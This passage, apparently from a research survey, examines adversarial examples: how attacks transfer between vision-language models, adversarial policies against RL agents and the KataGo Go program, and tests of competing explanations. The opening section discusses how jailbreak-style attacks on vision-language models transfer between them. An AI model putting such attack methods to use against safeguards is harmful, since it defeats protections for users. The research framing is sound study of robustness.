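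Their explanation is that each adapter converts images into vectors in its own way, so an image is not really input data for the language model. A perturbed image acts like an attack on the model's representation, in directions that have little meaning in another model. Text reaches all the models in the same form. Consistent with this, text attacks built on two of 16 models transferred to some of the other 14 at rates of up to 100 percent. But rates for a single attack ranged from 0 to 100 percent. They were higher between models that shared a language model, while sharing an image network made little difference.

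Gupta and colleagues also bypassed the adapter by attacking the vectors it passes to the language model. These attacks transferred, which supports their view that the adapter is what blocks image attacks. But at that same point, the representations of ordinary pictures were dissimilar for every pair of models they compared, which would seem to predict that the attacks would fail. They probably transferred because they were in effect attacks on related language models, regardless of what the adapters did with real pictures.

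The explanation has two other gaps. First, all these models receive the same pixels, so in the proof's terms an image attack is an attack on the input, and it should transfer if the models compute similar functions of images. It doesn't transfer, so the functions must be dissimilar, at least for such unusual images, and the adapter is only one possible reason. Second, the explanation doesn't cover Chameleon, a family of models that combine images and text from the start instead of through an adapter. Rando's group found no transfer between Chameleon models either. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models' image representations are also dissimilar, but did not test this.

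Some image attacks also appear to transfer, judging by the title of a 2025 paper that Gupta and colleagues cite, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, by Kai Hu, Weichen Yu and others. This would be compatible with the 2024 failures if transfer depends on the attacker's goal. Making a model misidentify an object may require changing only what the image network detects, whereas making it answer a request it would normally refuse requires control over the language model as well.

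### What success and failure leave open

Successful transfer shows that an attack isn't specific to one set of weights, but it doesn't prove that the models share a predictive feature. They could share a blind spot instead, and most experiments make that hard to rule out. Crawford and colleagues' measure has the same uncertainty. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap* notes that researchers commonly test transfer between models trained on the same benchmark, which has probably inflated the rates. The strongest evidence for shared features therefore comes from results that measure more than the transfer rate, such as Ilyas and colleagues' work linking transfer to learning, or Waseda and colleagues' work on whether models agree on the wrong class.

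Failed transfer does not prove a bug either. Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which both models use real patterns and neither is fooled by attacks on the other. They started with a linear and a quadratic classifier of 3s and 7s, each more than 98 percent accurate. Over 60 percent of attacks transferred between the two. Then they altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s.

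Neither pixel alone predicts the digit, so a linear model can't use them. A quadratic model can multiply them, and the sign of the product predicts the label perfectly. After retraining, an attacker could fool the quadratic model by reversing the relation between the two pixels, and the linear model by making the usual faint changes to the strokes. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required combining the two perturbations. If we judged by transfer alone, we would count both attacks as bugs, even though each one reverses a pattern that predicts the label.

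## Exploits of game-playing and reinforcement learning agents

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, a reinforcement learning agent makes a long series of decisions. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each observation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. An attacker can slightly alter the agent's observations, which extends the perturbation attacks on classifiers to every step of a game. An attacker can also use an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to beat one particular agent using only legal moves.

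### Altering what an agent observes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied Goodfellow's one-step attack to agents that play four Atari games from the screen image. A game screen has no true label, so they treated the agent's preferred action as correct and perturbed the image to make that action less likely. In many cases, an L-infinity budget of 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. Such a change is too small for an 8-bit image to record, so an attacker could make it only inside the agent's software.

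Under an L1 budget, the attack changes a few pixels a lot. In Pong, it drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed. A person might have followed the false ball too, so this isn't clearly an adversarial example. Perturbations designed for one agent also worked against agents with different starting weights and, less well, against agents trained with a different algorithm.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) tests whether a perturbation computed for one screen still harms an agent when added to every screen of a new playthrough of the same game, or of a different game. Damage is 0 if the agent's score stays normal and 1 if the agent does as badly as it would by always choosing the worst action. With an attack that favours changing few pixels, same-game perturbations did damage of 0.52 to 1.00 across six games,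 compared with at most 0.08 for random noise of the same size. Perturbations from a different game did damage of 0.31 to 0.99. With another standard attack, however, perturbations from other games did no more harm than noise in three of the six games.

Korkmaz concludes that agents learn non-robust features that different games share. The evidence for such features is stronger within a game than between games. In CrazyClimber, about 71 percent of the changed decisions switched to the same action, as if the perturbation contained a cue for it. But there is no obvious reason why a pattern that predicts good moves in CrazyClimber would also predict them in Pong. The agents were all trained in a similar way, and a sensitivity caused by their architecture could also explain why perturbations transfer between games.

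Adversarial training helps against altered observations, but it can greatly reduce an agent's performance when there is no attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots to run. On the HalfCheetah task, an ordinary agent scored 5,048 without an attack and −213 under the worst of six attacks. An adversarially trained agent scored 1,412 and 1,079 in the same conditions. They argue that a single policy could be best in both conditions, but that a strong attacker during training creates poor solutions in which learning gets stuck. Their theory allows only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged, so it largely assumes that high performance and robustness are compatible.

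### An opponent that never stands up

Outside a laboratory, an attacker can rarely edit an agent's observations directly. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit the pixels in its camera image. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, therefore asked whether an opponent could make an agent fail through its behavior alone.

They attacked simulated robots that had learned two-player games through self-play, in which agents improve by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves or their opponents. The agent under attack, called the victim, no longer learns. The attacker can therefore treat it as part of the environment. If $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$ after both players act, the attacker faces a one-player problem with

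$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)}\left[T(s' \mid s, a, a_v)\right],$$

where $a$ is the attacker's action and $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem without access to the victim's weights or gradients. The adversary received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the victims' training.

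In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games against the runner. An adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check that the runner was reacting to what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. They left the rest of the game unchanged.

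| Opponent | Opponent's wins, runner observes it | Opponent's wins, runner doesn't observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The runner does worse when it can't see a normal blocker, but it becomes almost unbeatable when it can't see the adversary. This means the adversary wins by influencing what the runner observes, not by getting in its way.

An unfamiliar opponent isn't enough to cause this failure. Opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in a sumo wrestling game, although they won 30 to 50 percent in a penalty shoot-out. Random movement made the activity inside the victims' networks almost as unusual as the adversary's movement did. The adversary must therefore find particular unfamiliar positions, much as a computed perturbation does far more damage than random noise.

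Gleave and colleagues also found that the attack worked better in sumo matches between humanoids than in matches between four-legged robots. The adversary controls 24 of the numbers the victim observes in the humanoid matches, but only 15 in the four-legged ones. They connect this to the theory that high-dimensional inputs make models more vulnerable. But four-legged robots are also harder to topple, so the comparison is weak evidence that dimension affects vulnerability.

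Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the old one had. It used a different method, lying on the ground to trip the runner. The defence may therefore have removed the original weakness but left a more ordinary one.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

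The simulated robots played worse than people would, so their failures might have been due only to a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Even without search, KataGo's network competes with top professionals, and with 4,096 visits it is far stronger than any person.

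Wang and colleagues trained their adversary as follows:

1. Start with a random network, so that it doesn't simply learn to play like KataGo.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learn only from the adversary's own moves.
3. During the adversary's search, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary search would assume that the opponent thinks like the adversary.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version or give KataGo more search.

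The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the attack against the modified program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It plays so that KataGo's stones form a ring, called a cyclic group, around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

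| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the rule about passing. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

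The adversary beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. It therefore wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by being strong at Go.

A player's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent scores against it than that opponent would score if both sides played perfectly. If two players take each colour equally often, perfect play gives each of them half the points. An adversary that wins 97 percent of its games against KataGo would then mean that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

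The adversary also won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat such programs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo.

People transfer the strategy to other Go programs much better than the adversary does. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move,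 and other players have since used the method against several more programs.

### Three defences that fail against new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with a cyclic group. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits per move. After more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits per move.

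Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the second defence, iterated adversarial training, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds, with 18 percent of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary. In the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to check whether the weakness comes from a convolutional network's focus on local patterns. They trained this program from scratch on games against itself, and estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

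| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
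| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, which saves a group of the adversary's stones. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

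Each defence works against the adversary it was built for. After nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, but new ones still won with rings that look only subtly different to a person. Over those rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones, which limited how many different attacks KataGo could train against.

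Iterated training did make KataGo harder to exploit when it could also search. The separately trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, whereas the original adversary easily beat the undefended KataGo with 4,096 visits. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so a current version might do better or worse.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a later design that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions that contained a cyclic group and let the original adversary play on from there. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70.4 percent of the time and the mixed network 23.9 percent.

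Nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network, however. Tseng's transformer lost 2.5 percent of games to the original adversary but 78 percent to a retrained one, so a low loss rate against a fixed attack is weak evidence of robustness. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of Ju's paper, acknowledges that other kinds of attack might still work.

### Self-play as a suspected cause

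Since transformers fail too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability. Idealised forms of self-play lead in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but in practice an agent that meets only opponents with the same strength and way of reasoning may never explore the moves that would expose its mistakes.

A mistake of this kind can sustain itself. Suppose KataGo's network wrongly evaluates rings as safe. The search relies on that evaluation, so in self-play neither copy of KataGo tries to capture a ring. The rings then survive in the training games, which seems to confirm that they are safe. Extra search doesn't help if it rarely reaches the capture.

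*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports direct evidence that self-play can produce misleading training data. It compared self-play games with perfect play and found positions where the player to move should have lost but won. In one game with a known mathematical rule for perfect play, ordinary AlphaZero training failed badly, but adding a training signal based on that rule fixed the problem. The added signal didn't always reduce the number of misleading results, so those results can't fully explain the failure.

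Ju and colleagues' results are evidence that self-play is not a necessary cause. Their networks for the full-size board learned from a million games between strong human players, yet the convolutional one still lost most games that began with a ring. These networks were far weaker than the full KataGo, so some losses may have had other causes. But the mixed network also predicted the final owner of each point on these boards more accurately, which suggests that recognising rings accounted for much of the difference between the two networks.

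If rings of stones rarely decide games between people, as in self-play, a network could learn the same wrong rule about them from either kind of data. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it to analyse games, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited its weakness with rings before they did.

### How game exploits compare with small perturbations

An adversarial policy has no perturbation budget to limit the size of the change it makes. In Go, its stones are as visible as any others, and it can take a whole game to build the position it needs. Robust accuracy therefore can't be measured over a fixed ball of inputs. Tseng and colleagues instead ask whether a program makes losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computing power an attacker needs to beat it, and whether extra search corrects its weaknesses.

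The errors also tend to be opposites. A small perturbation makes an Atari agent change its action when the right action has stayed the same, whereas KataGo keeps predicting a win while the adversary turns the game into a loss. KataGo's error is therefore closer to an invariance-based adversarial example.

Perturbation attacks usually follow the model's gradient, whereas Gleave's and Wang's adversaries learned by trial and error. This difference is weak evidence about what causes the vulnerabilities, because decision trees have adversarial examples without usable gradients, and because attackers can also use gradients to find large, physically possible changes. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) used gradients to choose where to leave an onion or a dish on a counter in Overcooked, a simulated cooking game. A few such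 objects greatly reduced the agents' rewards, although the objects barely got in their way.

Attacks on image models and on Go programs can both work on models that the attacker never trained against. A person can't copy a faint pixel pattern by hand, but Pelrine learned the cyclic strategy and adapted it to new programs. This suggests that the Go programs share a mistake about the game, not just similar responses to one adversary's moves. However, an attack on the latest version of KataGo worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training but not on a much earlier one.

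Adversarial training against PGD gives image classifiers some protection from new PGD attacks within the same budget. Training KataGo against one ring gives it much less protection from slightly different rings. A fairer comparison may be with image attacks of a kind the network never trained against, where protection also carries over poorly. In both settings, adversarial training can also reduce ordinary performance. Gleave's runner lost 48 percent of games to a normal blocker before it trained against both the blocker and the adversary, and 57 percent afterwards.

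Inputs that were rare in training contribute to the failures of both image classifiers and game-playing agents. Ordinary adversarial images lie off the data manifold, and cyclic groups were presumably rare in KataGo's early training games. Wang and Liu found it useful to discard changes that the cooking agent had often met in its normal games. But rarity can't fully explain the failures, because Gleave's random opponents were unfamiliar and mostly harmless. Cyclic groups were also no longer rare for the version of KataGo that played 18 percent of its training games against adversaries that used them.

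### One gap in generalization or a separate failure

The case for a common cause is that image classifiers, simulated robots and Go programs all do well on typical inputs but fail on inputs that an optimiser finds, and fixing the known failures leaves others nearby. On this view, training controls average performance but leaves behaviour poorly determined in unusual cases, such as perturbed photographs or strange board positions. Gleave and colleagues suggest a closer link to Ilyas's explanation, since their runner may rely on features that help against normal opponents but are easy for an adversary to manipulate.

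To investigate what goes wrong inside KataGo, Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which breaks the ring in one of them. The network's internal responses were fairly similar up to its 25th layer but differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th. Training on cyclic positions changed the same parts in a similar way. These results suggest that a specific computation handles rings badly. It could be a shortcut of the kind that classifiers learn, or a faulty concept with no counterpart in image recognition.

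One argument for treating the Go exploit as a separate failure is that the mistake is easy to describe, while the effect of faint perturbations on photographs is not. KataGo misjudges whether a ring of stones can be captured, and a person can explain to a beginner how to avoid the trap. KataGo's main developer suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. The transformer also misjudged rings, even on boards of 11 by 11 points, which counts against convolution as the cause. Both networks may still have learned a poor method from similar games. Image classifiers, by contrast, are vulnerable without any self-play.

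Poor exploration and poor generalization may each explain part of the failure in Go. Poor exploration would explain why KataGo didn't initially learn about rings. KataGo then trained on thousands of games against ring-building adversaries and still didn't learn a rule that covers new rings. Exploration doesn't explain this second failure, which looks more like the poor generalization found in image classifiers.

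Training against a varied population of opponents could help show whether Go programs lose to the cyclic attack because they explored too little or because of a common gap in generalization. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that keep adding new strategies to such a population and might find the attack without help. If a Go program trained this way withstood newly trained adversaries, lack of exploration would be the better explanation. If it learned to handle every ring of stones in its training but still lost to new ones, the case for a common gap in generalization would be stronger.

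## How well each explanation has predicted new results

Researchers built most of these explanations to fit results they already had, so a good fit with those results proves little. A correct prediction is better evidence, especially if it came before the result, rival explanations would have predicted something else, and the result survived stronger attacks.

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trace adversarial examples mainly to networks' uncertainty about their own predictions. They found that the error rate grows as a power of the perturbation's size for linear models, ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones. The same law held for networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which had no real patterns to learn. Because the law holds whatever a model has learned, we can't use it to decide which explanation is right. It is also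 unsurprising, because the share of inputs within a small distance of a smooth boundary grows roughly in proportion to that distance.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test | Outcome | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much linearity | One gradient step fools networks, and less linear networks resist | One-step attacks; later measurements of curvature | First part held, second part mostly failed | Why some linear classifiers are robust |
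| Too little data | Robustness takes more data than accuracy | Smaller and larger training sets | Held | Why ordinary training can stay fragile with 66 million images |
| Non-robust features | A network can learn real classes from perturbations alone | Relabelled images | Held, including under the fixed rule | Bugs |
| Non-robust features | Ordinary training on a "robust dataset" gives a robust network | Rebuilt CIFAR-10 images | Held in part at small budgets, failed at 8/255 | Why fragile features return |
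| Memorized label noise | Wrong labels harm robustness more than accuracy | Random and human labelling errors | Held for random errors, weakly for human ones | Fragility without wrong labels |
| Superposition | Less overlap between features gives more robustness | Toy networks; image classifiers with a narrow layer | Held in toy networks, had little effect in the classifiers | Fragile linear classifiers |
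| Tilted boundary | Attacks leave the data manifold | Computer-drawn letters | Held | Why perturbations teach other networks about real classes |
| High-dimensional geometry | Attacks get easier as dimension rises | Images of different sizes | Held for ordinary networks, not for the best possible classifier | Why adversarial training works at all |

Several of these researchers claimed less than their titles suggest, so evidence for a second cause doesn't refute them. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) attribute the difficulty of training robust classifiers "at least partially" to a shortage of data. Gorton and Lewis say superposition may be a major factor, "or even the primary cause", and Stevinson and colleagues present it as a complement to other explanations. Ilyas and colleagues also allowed for other causes.

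### Linearity

If deep networks behave almost linearly around each input, one step along the gradient should be enough to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues derived their one-step attack from this idea. A convolutional network misclassified 87.15 percent of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, with an average probability of 96.6 percent on the wrong labels. The researchers also moved a handwritten 4 increasing distances along the attack's direction. The network's score for each class changed in nearly straight lines, and its wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of distances. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, because in that case the network should soon have returned to the correct label.

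If adversarial vulnerability came from quirks of single networks, an ensemble should resist attacks because the quirks would cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ensemble of twelve networks trained on MNIST with different random seeds. With a budget of 0.25, attacks on one member gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9 percent, compared with 91.1 percent for attacks on all twelve. This counts against quirks as the main cause at large budgets, but it provides little evidence about small ones, where Crawford and colleagues later found most of their bugs.

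The linear explanation also predicts which wrong answer a network gives. If all networks roughly resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, a deep network should make the same mistakes as that classifier. When an attack on a deep network fooled both, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance.

But a radial-basis network, which is far from linear, also agreed with the deep network 54.3 percent of the time, and with the linear classifier about as often. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the radial-basis network's behaviour has a strong linear component. The agreement is weak evidence for this, because almost any model would confuse some digits, which would produce agreement without linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain every mistake that models share.

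Later evidence goes against the prediction that less linear networks are harder to fool. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training makes a network much more linear near its data. Penalising curvature directly during training made networks about as robust as adversarial training did.

A short calculation shows how curvature can hurt. Suppose an attacker makes a change of L2 size $r$ in a direction in which the loss has slope $g$ and curvature $c$. The loss then rises by about

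$$gr + \tfrac{1}{2}cr^2.$$

With $g = 1$, $r = 0.5$ and $c = 10$, the slope adds 0.5 to the loss and the curvature adds 1.25, so making the loss straighter removes the larger part of the damage. A linear model is fragile when its slope is steep, and in Goodfellow's formula, $\varepsilon m n$, the damage increases with the average size of the weights, $m$.

Barati and colleagues say the linear explanation also predicts that every linear classifier has adversarial examples and that the problem worsens as the number of inputs grows. Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images and enlarged digits contradict both predictions. The derivation by Goodfellow and colleagues still holds, because it shows only that a linear model can have adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. But they also concluded that linear models lack the capacity to resist perturbations, and the half-noise classifier shows that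 this is wrong.

### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues compared how many examples a learner needs to classify inputs and to classify them robustly. In their main toy task, an input consists of $d$ numbers, and each is

$$x_i = y\,\theta_i + \text{noise},$$

where $y$ is the label (1 or −1) and $\theta_i$ is a hidden value that the learner must estimate. A simple learner averages $y \cdot x$ over the training examples, uses the averages as weights, and answers with the sign of the weighted sum.

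Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers, each hidden value is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4. After one training example, the weighted sum for a new input is about 10,000 in the right direction, give or take 1,700, so the learner is almost never wrong. But its weights are mostly noise. An attacker who shifts each number by 0.5 against its weight moves the sum by about 16,500, which flips nearly every answer. After 16 examples, much of the noise has averaged out, so the same attack moves the sum by only about 5,800 and leaves nearly every answer unchanged.

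When the noise is about the largest that still allows learning from one example, the number of examples needed for robustness is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. The attacker can subtract from an input everything that the training examples reveal about the hidden values. With few examples, this change is small enough to fit within the attacker's budget, and afterwards the two classes look the same to any learner that has seen only those examples. One perturbation per class works against every model, so a shortage of data could also explain transfer.

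With enough examples, the simple linear learner is as robust as any model can be on this task, which is further evidence against linearity as the cause of the vulnerability.

The theory implies that robust accuracy on real images should keep rising with more data after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Schmidt and colleagues found this on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to resist attacks on practically all its training images, so it evidently had enough capacity to be robust on them. But it resisted attacks on only 47 percent of test images, although it classified about 87 percent correctly when they were unaltered.

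Their most specific prediction came from a second toy task, in which every input value is 1 or −1. A model that thresholds its inputs can undo any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra training examples to become robust, whereas a linear model does. They replaced the first layer of their networks with a fixed thresholding step. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. With thresholding, even ordinary training gave nearly the best robustness known against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference, as the theory suggests for photographs. Mądry and colleagues had already seen robust MNIST networks learn such thresholds, so only part of this was new.

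If CIFAR-10 was too small for robust training, adding more images should have helped, and it appears to have done so. Partly by using synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that scored nearly 30 points higher on RobustBench than Mądry's. The score was measured with AutoAttack, so it doesn't depend on a weak test.

Larger networks and more computing power also contributed. If an image generator learns only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, its output contains no new information about the classes, so gains from such images would show that earlier training made poor use of the data, not that the data held too little information.

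Ilyas and colleagues also expect extra data to help, because adversarial training discards non-robust features and so gets less information from each image. The gains from extra data therefore don't favour the data-shortage explanation over the non-robust features one. Peng and Yang's theory of memorized noise predicts that extra data will hurt models that fit every label exactly.

Extra data also affects accuracy on unaltered images. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that accuracy and robustness conflict when training data are scarce but rise together when they are plentiful. But *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that as the training set grows, the accuracy of adversarially trained models on unaltered inputs can improve, get worse, or get worse before improving. That finding doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues,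 who studied accuracy under attack.

The fragile network that Kindermans and Staats trained on 66 million images is consistent with Schmidt's theorem, which shows that robust learning can require more data, not that more data will make ordinary training robust. The theorem does not explain why ordinary training so often finds a fragile solution when the data would support a robust one.

### Ordinary training on a robust dataset

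If fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, then ordinary training should produce a robust network once those patterns are gone. Explanations that blame the architecture, ordinary training or the number of dimensions predict no such gain, because none of these changes. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust dataset" to test this:

1. Adversarially train a network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
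3. Alter the starting image in 1,000 gradient steps until the network's last internal layer responds to it much as it does to the original image.
4. Give the result the original image's label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image is random, any pattern the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. The new network classified 85.40 percent of unaltered test images correctly and had some robustness. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1. The resulting network classified 87.68 percent of unaltered images correctly but had almost no robustness.

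Two later studies tested the prediction again. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Study and attack | Budget | Ordinary training | Ordinary training on the robust dataset | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD | L2, 0.25 | 4.5% | 48.2% | 82.5% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD | L2, 0.5 | 0.0% | 21.9% | 70.9% |
| Li and colleagues, AutoAttack | L2, 0.5 | – | 18.9% | – |
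| Li and colleagues, AutoAttack | L-infinity, 4/255 | – | 12.4% | – |
| Crawford and colleagues, PGD | L-infinity, 3/255 | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues, PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the robust dataset gives a false sense of robustness. But at the L2 budget both studies used, AutoAttack, the stronger attack, gave an accuracy only three points below the original figure. The two groups mainly disagree about whether accuracy of about 20 percent under attack should count as robust.

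The details of training mattered more. Removing random flips and crops of the training images lowered robust accuracy from 19.5 percent to 8.2 percent. When Li and colleagues trained on a robust dataset with contrastive learning instead of labels, robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255 was 0.23 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the images alone determine robustness.

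The gap between 2.0 and 61.6 percent at 8/255 could mean that a robust dataset removes fragile features but doesn't protect against bugs. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring the share of successful attacks on the new network that were bugs, which was only 9.6 percent at 8/255. They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged in the new network. They also used the new network to build a second dataset in the same way, and its images resembled those made with an ordinary network more than those made with a robust one.

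Their conclusion is convincing at a budget of 8/255 but less so at smaller budgets. At 3/255, 40.3 percent of successful attacks were bugs. The attack lowered the network's accuracy by about 42 percentage points, so bugs account for roughly 17 of those points. An adversarially trained network lost fewer than 5 points. The lack of protection against bugs therefore explains a good part of the gap between the two networks at that budget.

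Crawford and colleagues suggest that fragile features return because robust features can themselves be made of many useful non-robust ones. What a network learns would then depend on how it processes an image as well as on the dataset. This may be right, but it changes the theory after a failed prediction. If nobody can reliably filter fragile features out of a dataset, the theory no longer implies that ordinary training on a robust dataset will yield a robust network. The weaker claim that the data matter still holds, because changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at 3/255 from 3.7 to 42.2 percent.

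### A correct prediction from a theory that doesn't apply

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. High-dimensional geometry predicts that as the number of pixels grows, the extra change needed to reach that answer, rather than any wrong answer, should become negligible relative to ordinary distances between images. If images were spread evenly over the space of possible images, at least half would lie within an L2 distance of about 1.2 of any class that filled a thousandth of the space. That bound stays the same however many pixels the images have, while ordinary distances between them grow.

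Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues derived a result of this kind and then tested it on real images of different sizes. Targeted attacks needed only slightly larger changes than untargeted ones, and the difference was smaller for larger images.

But real images aren't spread evenly, and their measurements had shown each class filling less of the space as resolution rises. Pal and colleagues had already proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. Larger images therefore came closer to meeting a necessary condition for robustness, yet networks became easier to fool. The prediction was correct, but the theory behind it assumes an even spread that real images don't have.

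### Six hypotheses in one study

Most studies test only one explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested six hypotheses by changing one suspected factor, or pair of factors, at a time.

| Suspected cause | What they changed | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | The penalty on large weights | A clear effect on confidence, but not on accuracy |
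| Class probabilities that must add up to 1 | Gave each class an independent probability | Lower confidence; better accuracy at small budgets, worse at large ones |
| Both of these together | Replaced the last layer with one that compares inputs with learned patterns | Better accuracy |
| Hard training images | Removed images that ten small networks had all misclassified | Better accuracy |
| Many classes | Trained on two to ten kinds of digit | Accuracy fell as the number of classes rose |
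| Classes that lie close together | Used three datasets with different distances between classes | Accuracy rose with the distance |

Removing hard images from CIFAR-10 helped more than removing the same number of randomly chosen ones, so the benefit didn't come from having a smaller training set. This fits the memorization explanation, since hard images include unusual and mislabelled ones. In the test of linearity, as with Goodfellow's radial-basis network, linearity seems to affect a network's confidence more than whether an attacker can fool it.

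For the last hypothesis, they compared the typical distance between classes with the typical distance within a class. They trained a ResNet-50 on three datasets of 11 classes each:

- photographs sorted by editing style, where two pictures with different labels can show the same scene;
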